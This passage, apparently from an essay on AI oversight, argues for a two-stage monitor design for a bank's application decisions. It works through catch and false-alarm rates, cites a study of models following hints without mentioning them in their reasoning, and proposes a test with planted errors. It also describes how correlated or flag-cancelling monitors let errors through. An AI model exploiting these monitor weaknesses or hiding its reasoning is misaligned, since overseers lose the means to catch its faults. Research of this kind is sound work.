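The second monitor should be able to add a flag but never remove one. Suppose the system gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong. The first monitor catches 60 of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct decisions. The second catches 30 of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct decisions. If the two monitors' results are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72% of the errors and wrongly flag 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5% of the correct decisions, or about 130 applications, compared with 90 for the first monitor alone.

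Suppose the second monitor could also cancel the first one's flags, and plausible reasoning led it to cancel a third of the justified ones. Twenty of the 60 errors the first monitor caught would then get through.

The figure of 72% is optimistic if both monitors use the same model. In the worst case, the second would find only errors that the first had already caught, and the total would stay at 60%. If the monitors come from different developers, each is more likely to catch errors the other misses. Running the second monitor only on applications that the first has flagged would also be a mistake, because the reasoning is most useful when the decision looks fine without it.

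The closest existing work to this design is by Gema and colleagues, who used one judge that read a model's reasoning but not its answer and another that read the answer but not the reasoning, so that neither judgment could affect the other. They were measuring how often models follow a hint without mentioning it, and didn't test whether separate judges catch more faults than one that reads everything. When they tried a judge from a different developer, it reported more admissions in every model's reasoning but ranked the models similarly. The case for separate stages in oversight is therefore inferred from the findings on anchoring and on reasoning, and still needs a direct test.

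A bank could run that test in a few days, because monitors can judge the same cases repeatedly without remembering them. It would plant 100 known errors among several hundred correct decisions, then compare the two-stage arrangement with a single monitor that sees everything. Suppose the two stages catch 72 of the errors and the single monitor catches 60, with 20 caught only by the two stages and 8 only by the single monitor. If the arrangements were equally good, the two stages would do this well or better by chance about 2% of the time. The bank should also count false alarms, since a second monitor that can only add flags will add some wrong ones.
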